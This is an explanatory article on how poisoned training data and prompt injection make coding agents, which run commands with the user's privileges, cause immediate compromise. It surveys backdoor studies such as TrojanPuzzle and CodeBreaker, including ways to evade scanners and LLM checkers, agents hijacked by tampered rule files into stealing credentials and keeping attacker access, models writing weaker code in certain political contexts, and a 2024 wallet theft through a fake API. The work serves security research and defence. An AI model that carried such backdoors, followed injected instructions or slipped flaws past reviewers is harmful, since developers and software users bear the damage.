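# How execution privileges turn poisoned code suggestions into immediate compromise

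## What changes when a code model can act

A code model is a language model trained on a large amount of source code to write software. Developers first used code models as autocomplete, where the model proposed the next few lines in an editor and a person decided whether to keep them. Many developers now also use coding agents, which are language models that work on software in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. These actions can include running commands on the developer's own computer.

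Code completion tools and coding agents both rely on models that learn much of what they know from strangers' material on the internet, and a stranger who plants the right material there can bias a model towards harmful output. The effect of that output depends on the software around the model. In an editor, it appears as grey text that somebody still has to accept. An agent may have already run it as a command by the time anybody reads it. The risk therefore depends largely on how many steps remain between a bad output and actual harm, and on how likely each step is to stop it.

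### Learning from public code, and tampering with it

A code model trains mostly by guessing the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in existing text. After each guess, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more likely. Completion inside an editor also has to fit the code after the cursor, so developers add a second exercise called fill-in-the-middle, in which they cut a file at two random points and have the model reproduce the missing stretch from the text on either side. Neither exercise tests whether the code is safe to run. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes both exercises for a model by JetBrains, which makes programming editors. That model trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, with the share of code rising from 23% to 59%, and went through its raw code from public repositories three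 times.

Nobody reads through the code beforehand either, because there is far too much of it. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open collection for training code models, holds more than 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The training version keeps 173 million of those repositories after filters for licences, near-duplicates, overlong lines, auto-generated files and the like. These filters check the form of a file, not what the code does when it runs, and Hugging Face warns users that the collection may contain malicious code. Other developers also filter by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a crawl that took only repositories with at least ten stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects, so ten accounts are enough to get a repository past this filter.

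Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, because a model that misbehaves all the time is easy to catch. The cue is called the trigger, and the harmful output or action that follows is called the payload.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) formalises backdoor poisoning for training data that comes in pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output the model should learn to give. The attacker takes a fraction ρ of the pairs and adds an altered copy of each, (τ(x), π(y)), where τ inserts the trigger into the input and π turns the output into the payload. Training on the clean pairs and the altered copies together ties the trigger to the payload and leaves the model's other behaviour mostly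 unchanged. In a chat model π(y) is text, but in a coding agent it can be an action, such as a terminal command. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a backdoor that triggers such an action an agentic backdoor.

An attacker may need to plant only a small number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents reliably backdoored models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so adding clean data gives less protection than one might expect. The backdoor in that experiment caused a denial of service by making the model produce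 gibberish, so the figure does not carry over directly to a backdoor that must produce a working command.

### One turn of an agent

GitHub's assistant Copilot began in 2021 as autocomplete, and by 2025 it could also edit files itself and submit finished changes for review (GitHub, 2025). In the autocomplete mode, which still exists, a suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor, and the user presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it (Microsoft, *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*). The suggestion doesn't change the file until the user presses Tab, and even then nobody has run the new text.

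A model inside an agent still produces only text. The harness, the program around the model, offers it tools, checks permissions and carries out the model's actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one turn through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the tool is the shell, which runs typed commands, and the argument is a command to display the README.

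Next the harness checks the call. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness allows ordinary actions but asks the user to approve anything outside a default scope, such as a file outside the working folder or a command that isn't on an approved list. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also lists policy rules and argument validation as possible checks. Some harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses those commands can reach. According to *YUL* (2026), when a user's own check blocks a call, the model receives the message about the block instead of a result, and the agent can try again with a different call.

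If the call passes, the harness runs the command, adds its output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user. According to Bolin, a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. A user who reads only the final message sees very little of this, and that message may not mention a command the user never wanted.

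### What the command can reach

An agent's execution privileges determine what it can read, change, run and reach. Syros and colleagues note that the model's outputs run with the privileges of the harness, "often the same as the user's". Operating systems grant access by account, so without further limits, a model's command run under the user's account has the same access as one the user typed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for its coding agent, says the agent can use any command the user could run, including package managers and git.

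Developers' accounts tend to hold credentials that are valuable to attackers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, gave two popular assistants normal coding tasks in projects that contained a tampered rule file, and recorded the commands that ran. The hijacked assistants searched the disk for cloud credentials and keys to other machines. They also created new user accounts and scheduled jobs to preserve the attacker's access. The cause was prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in a file that the assistant reads while working, rather than poisoned training data. The two attacks require very different defenses but can do similar damage, because a command with the same rights reaches the same files whether a rule file or a poisoned training set led the model to emit it.

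Four of an agent's powers deserve separate attention:

- Shell commands reach whatever the user's account reaches: files, stored passwords and keys, and any other machine that those keys open.
- Package installs bring other people's code onto the machine, often with a script that runs during installation, and can add that code to the project for everyone who builds it later.
- Pipeline edits change the instructions for continuous integration (CI), the shared machines that build, test and often release a project automatically when its code changes, and so can reach the credentials those machines hold.
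- Pushed commits, which are changes sent to the shared repository, reach colleagues who fetch the code, automatic builds and eventually the people who use the software.

An agent with a shell can often use it to do the other three things. They are still worth separating because they cause harm in different places and take different work to undo. For example, Anthropic's agent saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit, but no such copy exists for actions on remote systems.

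### Two chains from bad output to harm

A poisoned model may suggest code with a latent flaw, a weakness that does harm only when someone exploits it after the code is in use. Before that can happen, the developer must accept the suggestion, the flaw must survive review and testing, the team must deploy the code, and an attacker must find the flaw.

Now suppose the same model emits a direct action, meaning a harmful command, install, file change or push that takes effect when the agent carries it out. The chain then has three steps: the model emits the action, the harness permits it, and it takes effect.

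Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the model produces the bad output in 40% of relevant cases in both settings. For the latent flaw, suppose developers accept 30% of the bad suggestions, half of the accepted ones survive review, half of those reach deployment, and attackers exploit 5% of what is deployed. For the direct action, suppose the harness permits 90% of the calls and 90% of the permitted ones work.

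Latent flaw: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0015

Direct action: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324

Out of 10,000 cases, the first chain ends in harm 15 times and the second 3,240 times, or 216 times as often.

Two of these assumptions can be compared with related data, and the other numbers are guesses. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users accept about 30% of the completions JetBrains' cloud service shows them, and gives a rate of 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. Those rates cover all suggestions, and developers might accept flawed ones less often. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that about 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever been exploited, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at roughly 1.3%. Published vulnerabilities are a poor match for a planted flaw, because most flaws in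 a company's private code never appear in a public catalogue and an attacker who planted one already knows what to look for. That knowledge could push the true figure well above 5%.

The direct action remains much more likely to do harm than the latent chain even if the guesses change considerably. With an exploitation rate of 1.3%, it is about 830 times as likely to do so. If every flawed suggestion were accepted, passed review and went into use, and the exploitation rate stayed at 5%, the latent chain would end in harm only 2% of the time, a sixteenth of the figure for the direct action. The comparison also shows how much safety depends on the harness. To bring the direct chain's probability of harm down to 0.0015 with the other two numbers unchanged, the harness would have to let through no more than one malicious call in 240.

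Multiplying the probabilities of these steps treats them as independent, and they aren't. A flaw subtle enough to get past the developer who accepts it will probably get past the reviewer too, so the real figure for latent flaws may be higher than the product. An agent may also try again after a blocked call, which helps the attacker.

The two results also count different kinds of harm. A latent flaw mostly hurts the people who use the finished software or the company that runs it, while a direct action starts with the developer's machine and spreads to whatever that machine can reach. A ratio of probabilities doesn't measure the size of the damage, and one exploited flaw in a widely used product could easily do more damage than several hundred compromised laptops.

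A latent flaw may sit in the code for months, during which a reviewer, a scanning tool or an outside researcher may find it. A direct action leaves no such interval once the harness has let it through. This delay gives defenders less protection than it used to, though, at least for flaws that attackers target. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

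The older chain also persists with agents. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes poisoned models that run inside coding agents and write vulnerable code when the developer's own code follows a certain style. The agent saves that code to the project as part of its normal work, and an attacker can later exploit the flaw, much as with an accepted autocomplete suggestion.

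## Poisoned autocomplete: the insecure suggestion that waits

Schuster, Song and colleagues demonstrated the older, slower attack chain in *You Autocomplete Me* in August 2021, two months after GitHub introduced Copilot. They planted files in the training data of two autocomplete models and got them to recommend insecure settings. Later experiments made the planted files harder to filter out and the resulting flaws harder to detect.

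### Three bad settings

Schuster and colleagues trained two models on 2,800 popular Python projects from GitHub. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode editor extension. It predicts only certain names in code, such as a module's methods and settings. The other was GPT-2, a general language model with a little over 100 million parameters, which can predict any next token.

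An attacker who poisons public code can't edit the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something developers type anyway. Schuster and colleagues picked lines where a programmer selects a security setting and poisoned the models to suggest an insecure one.

The best known of these choices is ECB (electronic codebook), the simplest way to use a block cipher, which encrypts data in pieces of fixed size. ECB encrypts each piece separately with the same key, so identical pieces of data become identical pieces of ciphertext, and anyone who holds the encrypted data can see where it repeats. The models also learned to suggest SSL version 3, a retired protocol for protecting connections. An attacker positioned between two computers can exploit it to steal login details, and its name in Python closely resembles that of a common and much safer option. The last bad choice was using too few iterations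 to turn a password into an encryption key. Schuster and colleagues cite a recommendation that programs repeat that calculation at least 1,000 times, so that each guess at the password takes an attacker more work.

Most of the attacks used between 800 and 2,400 planted files. Getting them into a training set looked feasible, since about 600 stars put a project among the 5,000 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, and several websites sold stars. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect by inserting the relevant lines into 1,500 test files and recording how often the insecure choice was the model's top suggestion.

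| Model | Insecure choice | Top suggestion before poisoning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Old SSL version | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | Too few iterations | 0.6% | 77.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia | Old SSL version | 0% | 39.5% |

The attack on Pythia's encryption setting mostly failed. ECB never became the top suggestion, but the share of files where it appeared among the top five rose from 72.8% to 91.8%, and editors usually show about five suggestions. Both poisoned models completed ordinary code as accurately as clean ones, so a company that tested only for accuracy would not have detected the poisoning.

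Schuster and colleagues also tried, with uneven results, to confine the bad suggestions to particular projects, which the model could recognise by text such as a project's name at the top of its files. In one set of tests, the poisoned GPT-2 put ECB first in 49.5% of files from the targeted projects but also in 22% of other files. Pythia was more selective with the SSL setting, putting it first in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others. When the attacker could retrain the finished GPT-2 model directly, instead of only planting files, the rates for ECB were 73.6% and 0.3%. Targeting matters for the later steps of the chain because the attacker gets no notice of who accepted the suggestion, but knows where to look if the attack was aimed at a single project.

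### Defences that cost more than the attack

Two of the defences that Schuster and colleagues tested look for traces that planted files leave in the model's internal activity. The test favoured the defender, who had some of the attacker's files for calibration. Even so, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 34% and 88% of the clean files, depending on the attack. Spectral signatures wrongly flagged between 18% and 90%, and in the worst case caught only 39% of the planted files. A company using either method would have discarded much of its training data and still kept some planted files.

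Fine-pruning did better. The defender removes the mostly inactive parts of the network and then trains the rest on a small set of trusted code. Before fine-pruning, ECB was GPT-2's top suggestion in every test file; afterward, it was the top suggestion in none. But fine-pruning lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for GPT-2 and seven for Pythia, whereas planting the files had not lowered it. A vendor with no reason to suspect poisoning would be unlikely to accept that loss. Even after fine-pruning, the SSL attack aimed at particular projects still succeeded in a third of Pythia's targeted files.

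### Getting past the scanners

The planted files of 2021 contained their insecure code openly, so static analysis tools, which search code for known bad patterns without running it, can find such files before training begins. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning could survive that check. Their Covert attack puts the insecure code in parts of a file that scanners normally ignore. Their TrojanPuzzle attack never includes the complete insecure code in the planted files, yet the trained model still writes it in full.

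They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them (0.2%) poisoned, and repeated this for four common kinds of flaw. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions contained the planted flaw. The openly insecure files succeeded on 41.9% of prompts, Covert on 41.3% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%. A developer who looks at only one suggestion would see the flaw less often, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 2021 rates, which counted only the top suggestion.

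Doubling the training set to 160,000 files with the same 160 poisoned ones left TrojanPuzzle at 20.0%, in line with the later finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was only slightly more resistant, at 18.5%.

Even when a flaw is hidden in the training data, the developer's own scanner can still catch it once the model writes the insecure code into a project. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack designed to evade this later check. It teaches the model disguised flaws that still work but match no scanner rule.

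One version of CodeBreaker was built to get past the language model GPT-4. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, it put a working web flaw into 141 to 185 of 400 suggestions when the trigger was present, depending on the length of training. Without the trigger, it did so at most once. The 2021 method produced the flaw about as often, but scanners and GPT-4 caught every instance.

Yan and colleagues then disguised 30 kinds of flaw and gave them to other language models to check. Llama-3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Making the checker more suspicious also causes false alarms. GPT-4 flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one of the same common programming constructs. These checkers date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so the miss rates may well be lower today. False alarms are a more general problem, because a team that gets too many tends to stop reading the warnings.

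### One ECB suggestion, from editor to breach

Suppose a developer at a health insurer is writing code to encrypt each customer's diagnosis before storing it in a database. The developer's autocomplete model has learned to suggest ECB. The times below are rough guesses at ordinary practice.

By this point the planted files have been public for months. The company that built the model could have removed them with a scanner, or tested the model on encryption tasks before release and noticed how often it suggested ECB first.

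The developer reaches the line that sets the encryption mode, sees ECB suggested in grey and presses Tab, all within a second or two. The developer is the first person at the insurer who could have stopped the insecure suggestion. Running the program won't expose the problem, because ECB encrypts and decrypts correctly, so every test that checks whether the data comes back intact will pass.

A scanner may examine the change within minutes of the developer sharing it. ECB is a textbook mistake, so the scanner should catch it in its plain form if the security team has turned on a suitable rule and somebody reads the result. A colleague then reviews the change over the next few hours or days. The reviewer has to notice one short word in what may be several hundred lines, and know what it means.

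The software may be released days or weeks later. A security tester, auditor or outside researcher could still find the flaw during the months or years the software is in use, but it gets harder to fix over that time. After release, the insurer has to decrypt and re-encrypt every stored record, and even then old backups remain weakly encrypted.

An attacker can exploit ECB only after someone steals a copy of the database by another route, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server, and the staff who guard the database could prevent that. Good encryption would have left the thief with unreadable data. Under ECB, a diagnosis short enough to fit into a single block always produces the same ciphertext, so the thief can sort the customers into groups with the same illness in a few minutes. Knowing one person's diagnosis then reveals the diagnosis of everyone else in that group.

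At least six people or teams had a chance to stop this, and the process could easily take more than a year. But most of those chances depended on someone knowing that ECB is unsafe and looking for it.

### What developers do with poisoned suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) observed 30 professional developers, with ten years of programming experience on average, completing three short tasks. Ten used a poisoned autocomplete tool, ten used a poisoned generator that wrote code from a description in English, and ten had no AI tool. Nobody told the developers about the poisoning. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address with a system command. The two flaws planted in the encryption task were the use of ECB, an insecure encryption mode, and a key written into the code instead of a random one.

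The table shows how many developers in each group had the flaw in their code and, in brackets, how many took it from the tool.

| Flaw | Autocomplete | Generator | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| Fixed key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Unsafe database query | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Unsafe system command | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

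Across the four flaws, developers took the planted code from the generator in 33 of 40 cases and from autocomplete in 13 of 40. Autocomplete users took it less often because most of them began by searching the web, not because they were more careful. When they pasted a complete example, the tool had nothing left to suggest. Several developers in the group without a tool likewise found an example or official documentation that used a safe encryption mode. The generator replaced that search and supplied the first draft, as a coding agent does now.

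Security expertise gave no clear protection. All three autocomplete users who accepted ECB worked in security, while the other six all ended up with a safe mode. One of the three had already chosen a safe mode but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error. "I'm so rushed to finish the solution," the developer explained afterwards. Four security specialists per group are too few to show that expertise makes things worse, but the results do suggest that knowing about a flaw helps little when a person is concentrating on making the program work.

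Yan and colleagues ran a smaller study with CodeBreaker. Ten programmers, six of them with security experience, requested code from a poisoned model whose answer contained two disguised flaws. Nine accepted at least one flaw, and the tenth edited the code but left a planted flaw in place. Eight of ten accepted the poisoned model's code and seven of ten accepted a clean model's, which was not a significant difference. The comparison is weak evidence because ten people are too few to reveal a moderate difference and each model came with a different task.

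Both studies took place in a laboratory, on code that nobody was going to use. People may take more care with their own company's product, although deadlines may limit that care. Oh and colleagues' participants came from only three companies, and more of them worked mainly in C or C++ than in Python, the language of the tasks.

Neither study passed the accepted code to a second person, so they measure acceptance and provide little evidence about code review. Oh and colleagues came closest to testing review with a quiz in an online survey. They asked 238 people, most of them students, to find the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, each with one flaw. Only 44 found the encryption flaw, and only 20 found both flaws. The participants knew the code was flawed and had only short snippets to search. Professional reviewers should do better, but they usually have more code to read and no warning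 that it contains a flaw.

On this evidence, human review was probably never a strong barrier against a small, plausible flaw. Developers with no AI tool wrote the unsafe database query nine times out of ten, so many reviewers would have written it the same way. The latent flaw was slow and unreliable as an attack mainly because scanners could catch the plain versions and an attacker still had to find and exploit the flawed code. In the earlier made-up example, raising the share of bad suggestions that developers accept from 30% to 80% would increase the cases that end in harm only from 15 to 40 in 10,000.

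### Weaker code in certain contexts

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned a model themselves and then measured the effect. Outsiders can measure what a released model writes but usually can't inspect what went into its training, so it's hard for them to tell a planted behaviour from an accidental one.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variants, for 30,250 responses in all. Another language model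 graded the security of each response, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded.

Without any such phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a separate test, it repeatedly asked for a complete web application with a Uyghur theme, and every version had severe flaws. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

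The size of the effect is uncertain. Each variant received 250 responses, so a figure like 27.2% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 121 variants, chance alone would make a few look worse than they are, so the most striking examples probably overstate the typical gap.

A similar report followed in October 2026 about Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) found that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code didn't remove the difference. Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the difference disappeared. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, which is a reason to wait for someone else to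 repeat the result.

Neither finding proves that anyone poisoned these models. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It favors the explanation that the model learned negative associations with certain groups while being trained to follow the official political line, and that these carried over into its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. Hirundo's result fits that explanation, since removing the political training removed the gap. But retraining can also weaken a planted backdoor, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

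The pattern of flaws also differs from the one in the poisoning experiments. Schuster and colleagues moved one particular setting from never to always, whereas DeepSeek-R1 made a variety of mistakes somewhat more often. Still, an attacker who wanted deniability might aim for such a small, diffuse effect. Proof of deliberate poisoning would have to come from elsewhere, for example planted files in the training data or records of how the company trained the model.

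Models' ordinary mistakes also make tampering harder to detect. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports on an October 2026 test in which the security company Veracode gave plain programming tasks to 18 models. The models introduced a flaw in 38% of all tasks and in about one in eight of those that tested for weak cryptography. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes another test, funded by the security company Checkmarx, in which four leading models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. With error rates like these, a single ECB suggestion is very weak evidence of tampering. Detecting a bias takes hundreds of comparable answers in different contexts, which an individual developer never sees.

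## The 2024 wallet theft: when the user runs the generated code

The weak encryption in the insurer's database could go unexploited for a year or more. In November 2024, by contrast, a user lost about $2,500 to code from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, within half an hour of running it. ChatGPT only wrote the code in a chat window and had no access to the user's computer.

### From an ordinary request to an empty wallet

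The user wanted a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on Solana, a blockchain (a shared public record of who owns what). *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) follows the conversation through the chat log the user published.

ChatGPT's first script was for Ethereum, and the user then asked for one for Solana, a different blockchain. ChatGPT wrote a harmless general script that left the choice of trading platform open. The user then specified that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular and legitimate Solana marketplace. Pump.fun had no official API for trading, meaning no address where a program could place orders. ChatGPT still supplied an address, which belonged to thieves, and the new script sent them the user's private key.

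A private key is the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone who has it can move everything in the wallet. Legitimate trading services never ask for it, because a user's own program can sign each transaction with the key and send only the signature. The generated script had a plainly labelled field for the private key, with a comment telling the user to fill in the real one.

The script then crashed. The user pasted the error message into the chat, tried ChatGPT's correction and got another error. After several rounds of this, the script ran and sent the key to the thieves, who emptied the wallet within 30 minutes.

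According to the heise online news report *ChatGPT*, the user had connected a main wallet instead of a separate one for testing, and later blamed the mistake on being in a hurry. Other people had probably lost money too. Azuma (2024) reported in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that an address the user had traced to the suspected attacker held more than $100,000.

### Documentation written to be found

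The thieves had prepared for this kind of request by spreading documentation for their fake API across GitHub, Medium, Stack Exchange and Postman, a site where developers publish and test APIs. The wording closely matched what someone trying to buy a pump.fun token with a script would type, and no official page competed with it because pump.fun offered no API.

The internet security company Netcraft investigated the same operation in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which describes tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted the false API. Several GitHub accounts with full biographies, profile pictures and believable coding histories shared one trading-bot project. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, where future models could learn from it. Some of these projects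 showed signs of AI coding tools.

GitHub quickly removed a repository that the user reported, but this did little to stop the operation. A registration record published by Gridinsoft shows that a replacement web address for the fake API was registered on 23 November 2024, two days after the user described the theft. Chen and colleagues found the address still working in August 2025.

### Training data or a web search?

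People often cite this theft as the first real case of AI poisoning. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called it that within a day, and Azuma thought ChatGPT had probably learned the address in training.

The evidence points more towards a live web search than training data. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* includes an editor's note that the user's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which appears when ChatGPT has searched the web. CryptoSlate also reports Yu's observation that the false API's web address was only two months old. A blog post about the theft, *ChatGPT* (2024), gives the model as "ChatGPT 4.0", which probably means GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, almost a year before anyone registered the address. OpenAI may have updated the model with newer material before the theft,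 so this doesn't fully rule out training. OpenAI's records could settle this, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it has published them.

A model can also produce a bad address by making it up. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had two models produce a web address for a postal service's online marketplace that didn't exist. A criminal registered the address 23 days later and put up a site to steal payment details. The model seems less likely to have made up the address in the wallet theft, because that address already existed and was documented all over the web.

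The cause matters for prevention because a search company can remove a fraudulent page from its results in minutes, while an address learned in training stays until someone retrains or alters the model. It made no difference to the user, because the script would have sent the key to the same place whatever the cause.

### The user in place of the harness

Bad code suggestions can cause immediate harm even without an agent. In the 2024 wallet theft, the user ran the generated code, and the money was gone in half an hour.

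Comparing poisoned autocomplete with a hijacked agent mixes up differences in the kind of code and in who runs it. Weak encryption does no harm until someone exploits it, whereas a script that sends away a private key does harm the first time it runs. In the wallet theft, the user did the job of an agent's harness by copying the code out of the chat, running it and returning the errors to the model. The attack therefore took no more steps than it would have with an agent.

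The user had several chances to stop but missed them all. They could have looked up the unfamiliar address or asked why a trading service needed the key. They could also have reread the script after the two error messages, or reconsidered when pasting in the key by hand. A different user, or the same one on a less busy day, might have noticed the problem, but when an agent runs the code, there may be no one in a position to notice.

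### Scam2Prompt: how often models supply such addresses

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to find out whether the theft was an isolated case. They started with two public lists of scam web addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries. Most of the sites had gone offline or couldn't be read as plain pages, leaving 28,570. A program extracted the visible text from each page, and a language model used it to write programming requests that someone interested in the page's services might make. One request was for code to automate check-in for an international flight through a named travel site.

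They gave about 265,000 of these requests to four models without web search, whose training data ended in 2023 or 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3. A program collected every web address in the resulting code and checked it with three detection services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. Code counted as malicious if any service flagged an address in it. On average, 4.24% of the generated programs counted as malicious, ranging from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

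An ordinary developer should expect a much lower rate. A model wrote every request from a scam page, with instructions to steer the answer towards that page. Many requests name the fraudulent service, as if the developer had already fallen for the scam, whereas the user in the wallet theft had named only a legitimate marketplace. Nobody ran the generated code either, so the audit measures how often models supply a bad address, not how often users would lose money.

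The detectors may also wrongly flag an honest site that criminals once hijacked, and they miss scams too new for anyone to have reported.

Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence that scam material has entered training data on a large scale. The four models, trained separately by three companies, all produced the same 2,029 malicious domains. But some of this overlap probably arose because a model can guess a likely address from the name of a service in the request. In one published example, the output labeled the address "assumed" and included a note to check it. The audit doesn't distinguish guessed addresses from memorized ones, which limits what can be concluded about poisoning, though code containing either kind can send a user's key to a thief.

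### Why 47.3% is not an everyday rate

For the audit's second test, Chen and colleagues gave 1,377 requests to seven models released in 2025. They started with the 3,150 requests, out of 265,114, that had led all four models in the first test to write malicious code. From these they took the 1,159 that didn't mention a known scam address and a random 400 that did. Three people then checked that each was a normal programming request, which left 1,377.

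| Model | Malicious code, share of all requests | Refused | Malicious code, share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

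These requests come from the worst 1.2% of an already slanted collection, and they were chosen because they had misled four other models. The result can help compare models, but it is a very poor measure of how often a developer would meet a scam address, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

GPT-4o's results show how much the selection matters. Requests were included only if GPT-4o had failed on them in the original audit. When Chen and colleagues reran them about two months later, GPT-4o failed on 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

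Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused two in five requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models answered, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives slightly different numbers, 1,559 requests and a range of 12.7% to 43.8%, which come from an earlier version of the audit. The later version drops 182 requests that the human reviewers rejected.

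### Guardrails and web search

Some companies run a second model, called a guardrail, to check requests and answers for harmful content, but guardrails caught few of these malicious programs. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, paired with a safety model, detected between 0% and 0.7% of them, depending on which model had written them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. This isn't very surprising, because apart from the address, the code looks like any other program that contacts an online service, and the text alone doesn't show who owns the address.

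Web search helped more. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check every address in its code, which cut its rate on the 1,377 requests from 50.0% to 29.4%. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing useful and the model used the address anyway. Search also has a weakness here, since it probably led ChatGPT to the thieves' documentation.

The simplest fix would be to check every address in generated code against lists of known scams before the user sees it. Chen and colleagues recommend this, and they knew of no major model provider that did it. It would have caught every malicious program in their audit, but only because the audit used the same detectors to decide which programs were malicious. New addresses would still get through until somebody reported them. The address in the wallet theft was two months old, and its replacement appeared within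 days.

### Newer models

The results Chen and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 cover only the models from 2025, which are now well behind the best available. Two other tests come fairly close.

The password manager company 1Password tested eight models on 30 scam scenarios, running the full set three times. Average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model. Every model made at least one critical error in every run. The weakest models typed passwords into fake login pages and emailed secret keys. Adding a 1,200-word file of safety instructions eliminated critical errors in four of the eight models.

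*The Long Con on the Web* (November 2026) tested three coding agents against staged web frauds in eight environments. Frauds meant to make an agent sign something for an outside party worked in all 24 cases, and those meant to extract private data worked in 17 of 24.

Both tests showed the model the fraud during the task, so they don't measure what a model learned in training. They suggest that better models avoid many ordinary scams, but that a patient attacker can still succeed. How often a current model would supply a scam address unprompted remains unknown.

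### People run unread code too

One could object that agents change very little here. People have long pasted code from forums and run it without reading it, and the victim of the wallet theft did the same with a chatbot's code. On this view, having a careless human in the loop is no safer than having none.

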